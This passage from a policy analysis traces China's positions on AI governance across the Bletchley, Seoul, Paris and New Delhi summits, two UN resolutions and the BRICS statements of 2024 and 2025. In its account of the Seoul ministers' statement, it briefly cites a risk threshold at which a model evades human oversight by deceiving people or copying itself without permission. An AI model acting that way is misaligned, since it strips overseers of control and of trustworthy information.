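The governments at Bletchley wrote much more about severe risks than China had. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, singles out "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, as well as some specialised systems. The governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that pursue something other than what people wanted. China's initiative has no separate category for the most capable models. It mentions "unpredictable risks", misuse by terrorists and human control, but never catastrophe. So China accepted a stronger description of the danger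 at Bletchley than the one it had written two weeks before.

Unlike the declaration, the initiative addresses the danger of military AI, calling on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about it.

Neither text requires anyone to test a model before releasing it. The Bletchley governments said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities. China's proposal to grade AI by risk is broader, because it would also cover ordinary systems such as software that screens job applicants. It would also give governments a larger role if they set the grades.

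The two texts differ most on who should set the rules. The Bletchley governments intended to cooperate through existing international forums and further summits, and the host of a summit chooses the guests. China wanted equal rules for all countries and discussions at the UN, where Russia and South Africa would be present too. Its treatment on the second day at Bletchley shows why it might prefer that. The texts are similar on letting countries take their own approaches. The Bletchley governments accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", and China asked for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries".

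### Seoul, May 2024

Sources disagree on whether China signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) reported that Chinese representatives signed it, while The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign. The official documents support The Independent. Neither the list of 27 countries and the European Union in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* nor the list of ministers in the statement's opening sentence includes China. The British government added a note that China had participated in person, with people from government, universities, civil society and leading companies.

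China had no chance to sign the summit's other main text, the Seoul Declaration. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to it at a leaders' session on the first day, and the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Canadian account may reflect confusion between governments and companies, since sixteen AI companies, at least one of them Chinese, signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025.

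The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further than anything China had endorsed. Governments planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless someone reduced it, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. For example, a model might substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The governments also planned to share test data and write testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions".

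No Chinese official seems to have publicly explained why China stayed out. Human rights language is unlikely to be the whole reason, because China had accepted some at Bletchley. The testing plans are a more plausible obstacle. China had no national counterpart to the British and American institutes in May 2024, and sharing test data with American agencies might have exposed how capable Chinese models were. Beijing may also have disliked endorsing the second day's text at a summit that had excluded it from the first day. These are guesses. Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Seoul list. Three current BRICS members (India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates) signed, as did Saudi Arabia.

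### Paris, February 2025

China sent a much more senior delegate to Paris. Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo, attended as Xi's special representative. He said China would work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the results of AI, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). Xi had written something very similar to the Shanghai conference in 2018. Zhang presented the 2023 initiative as China's answer to the problem of governing AI, and invited foreign software developers to a conference in Shanghai ten days later.

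China signed the final statement, and the United States and Britain declined to. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories. DW (2025) reported that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against "excessive regulation". A British spokesperson made almost the opposite complaint, saying that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and dealt too weakly with national security.

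The signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. Their priorities in the text from the AI Action Summit (2025) included bridging digital divides and faster progress towards the UN's development goals, both of which suited China. The text did not include the thresholds planned in Seoul. Concordia AI judged that the summit had produced no concrete safety measures comparable with those of the two earlier meetings. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not, although they had signed the Seoul text nine months earlier without China. The change of government in Washington in January partly explains this reversal, but the new text also put less emphasis on safety testing and more on development.

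### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit was held in New Delhi, seven months before BRICS leaders met there. China again sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang. He presented Xi's initiative and said AI brought risks that countries must deal with together, according to the I-AIIG (2026), an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University. He gave more attention to development, including support for the Global South and a UN resolution on capacity-building.

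The Chinese delegation was small by some accounts. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reported that one participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the meeting overlapped with Chinese New Year. But China had worked on the documents beforehand. Liang Zheng, a vice-dean of the Tsinghua institute, was the Chinese expert in one of the working groups and made detailed recommendations on its results and on the summit's final texts.

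This time China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) gave an early count of 86 countries, and the list later reached 90, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Every BRICS member except South Africa is on the list.

The organisers had to ask for very little to get that many endorsements. The participants at the AI Impact Summit (2026) mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. They do not mention catastrophic risks, thresholds or human control. The English text uses "security" but never "safety", a distinction that would be lost in Chinese, where one word covers both. Critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public. China's endorsement in New Delhi is therefore much weaker evidence of its position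 on AI safety than its endorsement at Bletchley.

The United States had meanwhile begun to compete with China in offering other countries access to AI. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, the US delegation offered to help other countries achieve "AI sovereignty" by buying American technology and running it themselves.

### A protest against export controls?

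The 2023 initiative can be read as mainly a complaint about American restrictions on technology. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's speech. Chinese officials must have drafted the initiative before then, but the first controls had already been in place for a year. The passage on exclusive groups and coercive measures describes those controls without naming them, and the word "malicious" in the Chinese text shows how strongly officials objected to them. The passage is also one of the few parts of the initiative that a particular government was plainly violating, whereas almost any government could say that it already complied with the points on human control or testing.

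China did not apply the principle consistently either. Since August 2023 it had required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

One argument against reading the initiative mainly as a protest against sanctions is that it covers both access and safety. Only one of its eleven suggestions deals with barriers, while several others concern testing, human control, privacy, bias and ethics. Two weeks later, China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which doesn't mention export controls. If removing the controls had been China's main purpose, it got little in return for signing. The initiative also doesn't make China's cooperation on safety conditional on access to chips.

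Some Chinese experts go further and argue that access makes AI safer. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, told an audience in Paris that open-source models help people find and fix vulnerabilities quickly, and that she worried more about some large companies' completely opaque models. According to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, from Tsinghua University's CISS, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied that bad actors could misuse open models, but granted that openness makes problems easier to find. In an article after the summit, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), Fu accused some countries of trying to shut down platforms for cooperation.

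The American controls explain the initiative's passage on barriers well, but not the rest of it. A long list of safety principles takes little effort to write, though, and China left most of them too vague to constrain it. It also did not rank them or include a rule for resolving conflicts between them. For example, if a Chinese company built a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the paragraph on open source would favour publishing the model, while the paragraph on terrorists would favour withholding it.

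## Capacity-building at the United Nations and the Kazan summit, from 2024

In 2023 Chinese leaders mostly asked other states to work together to prevent AI's risks and to agree on rules. From 2024 they emphasized capacity-building more, which means training, equipment, funding and advice that help a country develop and regulate AI itself. China had called for such aid in 2023 but had not promised any. In July 2024 it got the UN General Assembly to adopt a resolution on the subject, and in September it announced its own plan. In October Xi presented a new AI centre to the BRICS leaders in Kazan, Russia.

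### Two General Assembly resolutions

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese draft, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also without a vote. According to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, 143 countries co-sponsored the Chinese draft, including the United States. The two powers had endorsed each other's texts within four months, but neither resolution is binding, so doing so required little of either country.

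China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and said the Chinese one focused on capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. But the American text was more specific about safety. In adopting it in March, members encouraged one another to find and reduce risks before an AI system goes into use, and called on governments to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. AGORA's database summary, *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), lists regulatory frameworks and data governance among the resolution's other subjects.

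The July resolution has a preamble and fifteen numbered paragraphs. In the preamble, the members agree that AI should be safe and that improper or malicious use could be risky. The numbered paragraphs are almost all about the gap between rich and poor countries. The Assembly encourages governments to put AI into their development plans, and asks richer countries for training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". It also asks for training data in more languages and for measures against algorithmic bias. The only task with a deadline is in the last paragraph, where the Assembly requests a report from the Secretary-General, "within existing resources", on the problems developing countries face.

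The South Centre (2024), a Geneva research organisation run by developing countries, described the resolution as also aiming to make AI ethical and equitable. The resolution offers few means of doing that. The word "testing" appears once, in a list of the stages of an AI system's life, and regulators are not mentioned, so a government could do everything the Assembly asked and still be unable to check whether a model was safe.

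China also used the resolution to pursue its complaint about American export controls, though in much milder language than in 2023. The Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and noted with concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder the technology, though governments can disagree about which actions those are. Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the negotiations, but in the same remarks he strongly criticised a US Treasury rule, proposed on 21 June, to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The resolution also refers several times to human rights, and the members noted the risks of open-source models as well as the benefits. These points were probably among the concessions needed for such broad support.

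Like the American text, the resolution covers only non-military AI. This made agreement easier, but it left out military AI, which China had raised before. The limit is also hard to apply, because an army can use trained engineers and computing equipment as easily as a hospital can. The members did not ask for any safeguard against military use.

### China's plan of September 2024

China's foreign minister, Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN meeting in late September. He said that China would take ten actions in five areas:

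- AI and digital infrastructure
- the use of AI in industry, including work on models and open-source communities
- public knowledge of AI and the training of staff
- data, including material in more languages
- safety, reliability and controllability

Wang set a number and a deadline only for training, promising ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The first workshop had already taken place in Shanghai, with participants from nearly 40 countries. In each of the other four areas, he said that China was "ready to" work with others but gave no budget.

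Safety came last, but Wang was more specific about it than Xi had been in Johannesburg. He offered to share policies and technical practices in "testing, evaluation, certification and regulation". If China did this in detail, a partner government could learn how Chinese officials examine a model before allowing its public release. Wang did not say which practices China would share, or whether they would include its tests for political content.

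Wang also asked for a governance mechanism "within the U.N. framework" in which all countries take part, and said a "biased or selective approach" would not work. He may have been thinking of the Seoul summit four months earlier. China's ambassador sent the plan to the Secretary-General on 15 October, and the UN issued his letter as a General Assembly document dated 23 October, the day Xi spoke in Kazan.

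Wang proposed a "group of friends", the UN's term for an informal circle of states that support a cause, to carry the plan forward. China leads the group with Zambia. By May 2026 it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). These figures don't show whether any participants wrote rules or tested systems after returning home.

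### Xi in Kazan

The October 2024 BRICS summit was the first since the group expanded that January. The leaders of India, Russia, South Africa and the four new members attended, and President Lula of Brazil took part online, according to *Xi Jinping Attends the 16th BRICS Summit and Makes an Important Statement* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In *Cementing solidarity*, a China Daily article, Zhang (2024) reports that Xi proposed a BRICS committed to peace, innovation, green development, justice and closer ties between peoples.

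Xi discussed AI in the part of his speech on innovation. He said that China had recently set up a China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center and was willing to work more closely with the other members to make use of AI's potential. He also promised centres for deep-sea research, special economic zones and industrial skills, as well as a network for digital cooperation. He did not repeat his Johannesburg requests to prevent risks together and to agree on governance frameworks and standards.

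China still showed interest in AI's risks. Wang had discussed them at the UN a month before the Kazan summit, and the Communist Party had called for AI safety oversight at home in July. Xi's AI passage in Kazan was also very short. Still, he had spoken to BRICS about AI fourteen months earlier, and his focus had since moved from security to economic growth.

The new centre also differs from the jointly agreed study group of 2023 in that China controls it. It is a Chinese institution that other members may work with, as the word order in "China-BRICS" suggests. China could therefore open it without the consent of India or anyone else, and choose what it does. The other members took on no obligation when Xi announced it. Its name includes the words "development" and "cooperation" but not "safety" or "governance". Xi did not describe its staff, budget or tasks.

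BRICS's *Kazan Declaration* (2024) lists AI among the technologies that could benefit developing countries under fair global data governance. It calls for a global framework that would cover cross-border data transfers and share the benefits of data with poorer countries. This is close to China's argument about access, but it concerns the data used to build AI more than the behaviour of the finished systems. BRICS leaders did not adopt a separate text on AI until their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025.

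### The UN panel and dialogue

Days before Wang announced China's plan, UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. In it they promised to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. China had supported discussions at the UN about an international AI institution since 2023, and the panel and dialogue were the first results open to every member state. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution that created the two bodies, which did not come from a Chinese proposal.

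The General Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who summarise existing research in an annual report, and the dialogue brings governments and others together once a year, but neither can make rules. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq and Denmark both welcomed the result. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its demand for "robust capacity-building". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, instead stressed the panel's scientific independence.

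The United States let the resolution pass, although on the same day it demanded a vote on another text and was the only country to oppose it. But in September 2025, the day before the UN launched the dialogue, the United States spoke out against it in the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, the United States forced a recorded vote on the panel's members.

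The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, whom Ukraine's representative linked to a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American representative as calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which could influence what the scientists study as well as what governments discuss.

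The Americans explained their position more fully at the New Delhi summit that month. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hold the technology back, as AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also credited Vice-President Vance with trying to turn the debate "from safety to opportunity". The Chinese and American governments had both moved towards offering AI to the rest of the world mainly as a source of growth, though they disagreed about whether the UN should have any say in it.

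In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). China's support for the UN was cautious. In September 2026 The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described Beijing as "not opposed" to international oversight in a UN framework.

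### The first dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. On either count, the dialogue drew far more governments than any of the AI summits.

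The scientific panel presented its first report, which its experts had written in three months. The report warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, named safety, red lines (uses or behaviours of AI that states would forbid outright), capacity and transparency as his priorities.

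In the session on AI divides, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" and asked states to focus on capacity-building, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), a report by China's foreign ministry. He also defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". China gains from that definition, because American officials were urging the same countries to buy American technology. A country that can choose its supplier freely may still be unable to examine the products.

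Speaking for the Group of 77, which wanted more than a free choice of products, Uruguay argued that the next divide would be over "the capacity to shape technology", including the ability to govern it. The Group of 77 (2026) asked for capacity-building to go beyond "isolated training activities" and strengthen universities, research centres and regulatory authorities. In July 2026 the group was also still calling on states to put ideas for voluntary funding into practice. UN members had requested these ideas in the Global Digital Compact, and the Secretary-General's 2025 report discussed them, including an expert proposal for a global AI fund.

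The meeting's co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, issued a summary, but the meeting produced no negotiated agreement. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN office for digital technologies (UN ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development if countries weigh its risks, the persistent gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The organisers also launched an online hub of UN resources on AI, which Richardson describes in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

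The co-chairs may have made the participants sound more united than they were. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by the Group of 77 and China's group of friends, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay, speaking for itself, explicitly mentioned human rights. It saw universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, as the one theme on which the dialogue might produce commitments. It found little in the statements about where states could prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) also notes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

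### Does capacity-building make AI safer?

There is a good case that capacity-building can contribute to AI safety. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel, told the Geneva meeting that developing countries generally lack the ability to evaluate AI, audit its safety and write standards for it, according to Xinhua. A country in that position cannot follow China's 2023 advice to sort AI systems by risk and test them. The Group of 77 accepted the principles of transparency, accountability and human oversight, but said that countries need concrete support to implement them.

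Suppose a health ministry buys a foreign AI system that decides which patients a doctor should see first. If its staff are only taught to operate the system, more patients will depend on a tool that nobody in the country has checked. If they also learn to test it on local patients' records and in local languages, they can find errors that the supplier missed. They then need the legal power to reject the system. A budget for "AI capacity" could pay for either course.

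| Kind of help | What it lets a country do | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment and networks | Run more AI | None by itself, and more systems to supervise |
| Open-weight models | Run and study a model without the supplier's permission | Helps skilled testers, but also people who want to misuse it |
| Training in the use of AI | Apply it in farms, schools and offices | Small, though trained users may notice mistakes |
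| Training for regulators | Write rules and question suppliers | Large if the law gives regulators power to act |
| Shared test methods and results | Check a system before buying it | Direct, for the risks that the tests cover |

Chinese programmes have mixed these kinds of help, so a single course can both train regulators and win customers for Chinese companies. Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation* (2024) describes a 20-day course that a BRICS innovation centre in Xiamen ran for 30 people from 16 countries shortly before the Kazan summit. The participants attended lectures on AI governance and on AI in public administration, and visited Chinese companies. A South African official, Dipuo Mazibuko, said that learning about standards and policy research could "improve our governance", a result that would support the safety argument. But she also praised Chinese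 applications of AI in cybersecurity, and a Brazilian participant was impressed by a Chinese platform for disaster prevention.

Regulators may be trained by people from the country that sells the AI systems they regulate. The training may still be good, and a country with few experts may have no better offer, but officials may learn to look for the faults their teachers consider important. South Centre warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that developing countries risk deeper dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. Training from several countries, or from the UN, would reduce that risk, as would training that uses a Chinese and an American model side by side.

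Capacity-building programmes can do little about some dangers. A well-trained regulator in Zambia, for example, can do very little if a company in China or the United States loses control of an advanced model during development. Preventing that depends on the developers and the governments that supervise them, and China's plan for developing countries places no new duty on either. Capacity-building does more to reduce harm from the systems a country buys and uses, and it may help that country's diplomats ask harder questions when the larger powers discuss those other dangers.

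## The BRICS leaders' statement on AI, Rio de Janeiro, July 2025

At their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, BRICS leaders adopted their first text devoted to AI, the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. It has a short introduction followed by 21 paragraphs under separate headings. Most of these paragraphs are about development, fairness and access to AI, and only one has "safety" in its heading. The statement was the members' fullest response so far to Xi's requests of 2023, but it was proposed by Brazil, whose concerns about AI differed from China's.

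### How Brazil put AI on the agenda

Brazil had made AI governance a priority for its year as BRICS chair. Patrick (2025), in *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform*, reports that Brazil's concept note of 13 February called for international frameworks to ensure fair access, protect human rights and prevent algorithmic bias. At the Paris AI summit, Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, had promoted AI governance as a subject for both BRICS and the G20, according to TV BRICS's *Brazil places AI governance at top of BRICS and G20 negotiation agenda*.

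The leaders' personal negotiators, known as sherpas, met in Brasília at the end of February, and all eleven countries endorsed Brazil's priorities, as Mustafa reports in *Brasil leads first BRICS Sherpa meeting with unanimous support for its priorities*. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told them Brazil would propose a leaders' declaration on governing AI "for Development". Agência Brasil's *Brazil's priorities for BRICS will be peace and environment, says Lula* (2025) quotes him saying that AI "cannot become the monopoly of a few countries or corporations". He added that large companies had no right to "silence or destabilize entire nations through disinformation", and he wanted BRICS to put the state back at the centre of the debate.

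In Johannesburg Xi had complained about governments that form exclusive groups. Lula complained about companies too, and BRICS members could agree more easily about those, since the largest American technology firms are based outside the bloc. The form of the text had still not been decided. Brazil's sherpa, Mauricio Lyrio, told Brasil de Fato that the countries had agreed to have "documents or principles" on AI governance, with the UN at the centre.

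Much of the statement's wording was ready by the end of April. The BRICS foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text that month, so Brazil issued BRICS's *Chair's Statement of the Meeting of Ministers of Foreign Affairs/International Relations* (2025) instead. AI does not seem to have been the obstacle, because the only objections in the footnotes, from Egypt and Ethiopia, concerned the paragraph on the UN Security Council. The ministers' long list of qualities AI governance should have, from "representative" to "grounded in personal data protection", appears unchanged in the leaders' statement. The ministers had also reaffirmed China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building, but the leaders called for capacity-building without naming the resolution.

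The sherpas finished their work between 30 June and 4 July. BRICS Brasil's *BRICS negotiators advance declarations on health, climate change, and artificial intelligence* lists AI as one of three subjects on which Brazil was pleased with the progress, but does not describe any bargaining. The public record shows who proposed the statement, but rarely who proposed or resisted a particular clause.

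### What China said

On 27 February, the day after Lula's speech, a Brazilian reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about China's main concerns in governing AI, and what BRICS should do if the UN moved too slowly. Spokesperson Lin Jian replied that AI should be "secure and under control" and that no one should use it for "perpetuating hegemony". He also supported "a greater role" for BRICS in AI governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 27, 2025*, 2025). He did not comment on Brazil's planned declaration or answer the question about the UN.

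As part of Brazil's programme for the year, China also co-hosted a BRICS forum on AI in Brasília during the industry ministers' meeting. The China-BRICS centre that Xi had presented in Kazan organised the forum.

Premier Li Qiang, who represented China in Rio, spoke about AI mainly as a source of growth. He wanted it to "empower all industries and benefit every household", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for commitment to building open world economy* (2025). He promised 200 training programmes on the digital economy and AI for Global South countries over five years, far more than the ten workshops China had promised in 2024. He also invited all countries to an AI conference in Shanghai later that month. According to the Fujian provincial government (2025), China announced a scholarship for BRICS countries and a joint research centre on "new quality productive forces", the Party's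 term for growth through advanced technology.

Xinhua reported no remarks by Li on the risks of AI. Its report is a summary and may have omitted some, but it did include his remarks on risks to the climate, the environment and health. Lula spoke more sharply, saying that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

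### The provisions

The statement is not legally binding. The leaders called it "a set of guidelines", to be applied through national law, international frameworks or technical standards. They often wrote "must", but usually without saying who must act, and they provided for no penalties. Official publicity made the results sound firmer. D'Auria's *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio* counts 126 "commitments" in the summit's general declaration, but that is the number of paragraphs, and in many of them the leaders only welcome or note something.

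| Subject | What the leaders agreed | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Strengthen AI governance through the UN and help to start its dialogue and scientific panel | Promise of joint effort, without dates |
| National sovereignty | Every country may write its own AI rules | Principle |
| Fair access | All countries have a right to develop and use AI, and cooperation should remove barriers | Principle, with a general request to other states |
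| Open source | Encourage open-source development and efficient open models | Encouragement, subject to national policy |
| Data protection | Create data governance frameworks that respect privacy law | Request to governments |
| Payment for training material | Protect copyright against unauthorised AI use and allow fair payment | Request to governments |
| Standards | Involve public bodies, standards organisations and UN agencies | Request to those who write standards |
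| Labour | Safeguard the rights and wellbeing of all workers | Principle |
| Environment | Limit AI's emissions, energy and water use, and electronic waste | Principle, without targets |
| Military AI | Outside the guidelines | Limit on scope, no restraint on armies |

On the United Nations, BRICS leaders wrote that states must "at all costs" avoid fragmented and duplicate efforts to govern AI. They also accepted "complementary roles" for regional bodies and for forums that include companies and civil society, so a government could still support other institutions. China proposed a new international AI organisation later that month. The leaders' most practical promise was to help start the UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created the following month.

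Sovereignty limits many of the other provisions. The leaders encouraged open source "in line with national policies and priorities" and wanted AI to serve development "in accordance with national laws". They went slightly further in the AI paragraph of BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the general text of the same summit. It repeats much of the statement's introduction but adds that international cooperation on AI should be "in accordance with sovereign laws". It also refers to a "more prosperous" future instead of a "more equitable" one, and to the needs of all countries, "including" rather than "especially" those of the Global South. The general declaration, which more people were likely to read, therefore had more about national law and less about equality in its AI paragraph. Different negotiators may have edited the two texts, so these changes are weak evidence of a dispute.

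The provisions on access would help China if other governments followed them. The leaders asked for easier access to AI technology and "critical components", which would include advanced chips, and wanted to avoid barriers to AI supply chains. They did not mention the United States or repeat China's 2023 charge of "malicious" obstruction. A government that restricts chip exports could call its controls a security measure and reject the request.

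*BRICS leaders to call for data protections against unauthorized AI use* (Paraguassu, 2025) reported on a draft before the summit opened and noted that big technology firms, mostly from wealthy countries, had resisted paying copyright fees for training material. In the final statement, the leaders called for protection against "exploitative data extraction" and for "fair remuneration mechanisms". They did not say who should pay, how much, or whether payment should cover models already trained. In the general declaration, they added that such payment should respect the needs of developing countries, which might justify exempting developers there. Strict payment rules would also raise costs for Chinese companies and for the open-source projects that the leaders wanted to encourage.

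The leaders also wanted developing countries to get secure access to good data without giving up privacy or national security. They referred to the BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding, which members had just concluded. The general declaration calls it a "roadmap", so it is closer to a plan for future work than a common data law.

The leaders wanted technical standards that let AI systems from different countries work together. They said these standards must not keep small companies or developing economies out of the market. Requiring a costly safety certificate could shut them out, but the leaders gave no guidance on how to weigh the safety benefit against the cost.

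The provisions on labour and the environment name specific harms but offer only vague remedies. The leaders cited work intensity, job losses and threats to workers' dignity, but gave employers no duties. In the general declaration, they "commit" to inclusive policies and stronger social protection to ensure "AI for good and for all". That phrase is almost the same as the title of the capacity-building plan China announced in 2024, so some Chinese wording probably reached the text through the labour negotiations. The leaders also wanted to reduce AI's environmental impact, but did not ask companies to report how much electricity or water they use.

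The guidelines "strictly refer" to non-military AI, like both 2024 UN resolutions. Leaving out military AI spared the members an argument, since Russia was at war and several others had active conflicts or rivalries. It also excluded a subject that might have been expected after Xi placed AI under political and security cooperation in 2023. The Rio Declaration puts its AI paragraph at the end of the part on global governance, immediately before the part on peace and security.

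### Everything on risk and safety

In the paragraph on safety, the leaders said countries must address "both immediate and long-term risks in accordance with national policies and security considerations". They also reaffirmed the importance of protecting "collectively" against malicious uses, and wanted developers to design systems so that people can detect and prevent misuse. Their examples were fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons.

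Under a separate heading on the public interest, the leaders promised to develop AI with "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". They also wanted transparent decisions and ways to hold people accountable. This is the closest the statement comes to addressing the loss of control of AI. Like China's 2023 initiative, it does not explain what control would require in practice, such as a way to shut a system down or limits on what it may do without approval.

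The leaders were more specific about social harms. They asked for "independent audit mechanisms" and standards for assessing the risk of bias, and named women, minorities, people with disabilities, children and the elderly as the groups most often affected. They warned that realistic fake content could manipulate opinion or incite unrest, and that relying too much on AI could weaken people's thinking. They also worried that AI models misrepresent cultures with little presence in the training data. Independent audits could prevent harm, but the leaders did not say who should conduct them or what should happen if a system failed.

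One paragraph concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the paragraph's heading, the leaders called for a "prudent approach". They wanted researchers to develop AGI ethically and use it to speed up economic growth. Like Lula in his warning about monopolies, they feared that AGI could increase inequality "if concentrated in the hands of a few actors". Spreading AGI among more countries would address that concern, but would not make it easier to control. In 2022 the five leaders had at least listed "singularity" among their worries about AI.

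The statement does not define a level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. It does not require companies or governments to report serious incidents, or ask members to test models together and share the results. It sets no deadlines and assigns no body to check what members do. The leaders promised to coordinate their positions in international meetings, invited suggestions from other developing countries and said they were open to revising the guidelines, but did not say when.

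Some members had already gone further than the Rio statement. India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Seoul ministers' statement in 2024, which included plans for risk thresholds and shared testing. Brazil's data protection authority has required immediate reports of high-risk incidents since 2024, according to *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai (Jiang 2026). BRICS governments were therefore familiar with these ideas, but the published documents do not show whether nobody pressed for them in Rio or someone objected.

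The leaders also left out the words "human rights", although Brazil had used them in its concept note. They referred once to "fundamental rights" and elsewhere to the rights of workers and citizens. They affirmed human rights several times in the general declaration, so they all accepted the term. Some members may have objected to linking it directly to AI, which could invite questions about surveillance.

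Russia's BRICS sherpa, Sergey Ryabkov, called the leaders' statement a milestone, but said after the summit that the group had no common rules on AI and that it was too early for a unified framework, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*.

### Xi's request and the members' answer

Each of Xi's requests in Johannesburg has a counterpart in the Rio texts, though sometimes a weaker one.

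| Xi's request, August 2023 | The leaders' texts, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let the AI study group play its full role | Absent from the AI statement, but the general declaration welcomes its terms of reference | Accepted as a technical matter |
| Exchange more information | "Policy exchanges and dialogues" on AI | Accepted, without any exchange of safety data |
| Cooperate more on technology | Open source, joint science, access to technology and components | Accepted and expanded |
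| Prevent risks together | Collective protection against malicious use, with other risks subject to national policies | Partly accepted |
| Develop governance frameworks | Voluntary guidelines | Weakened |
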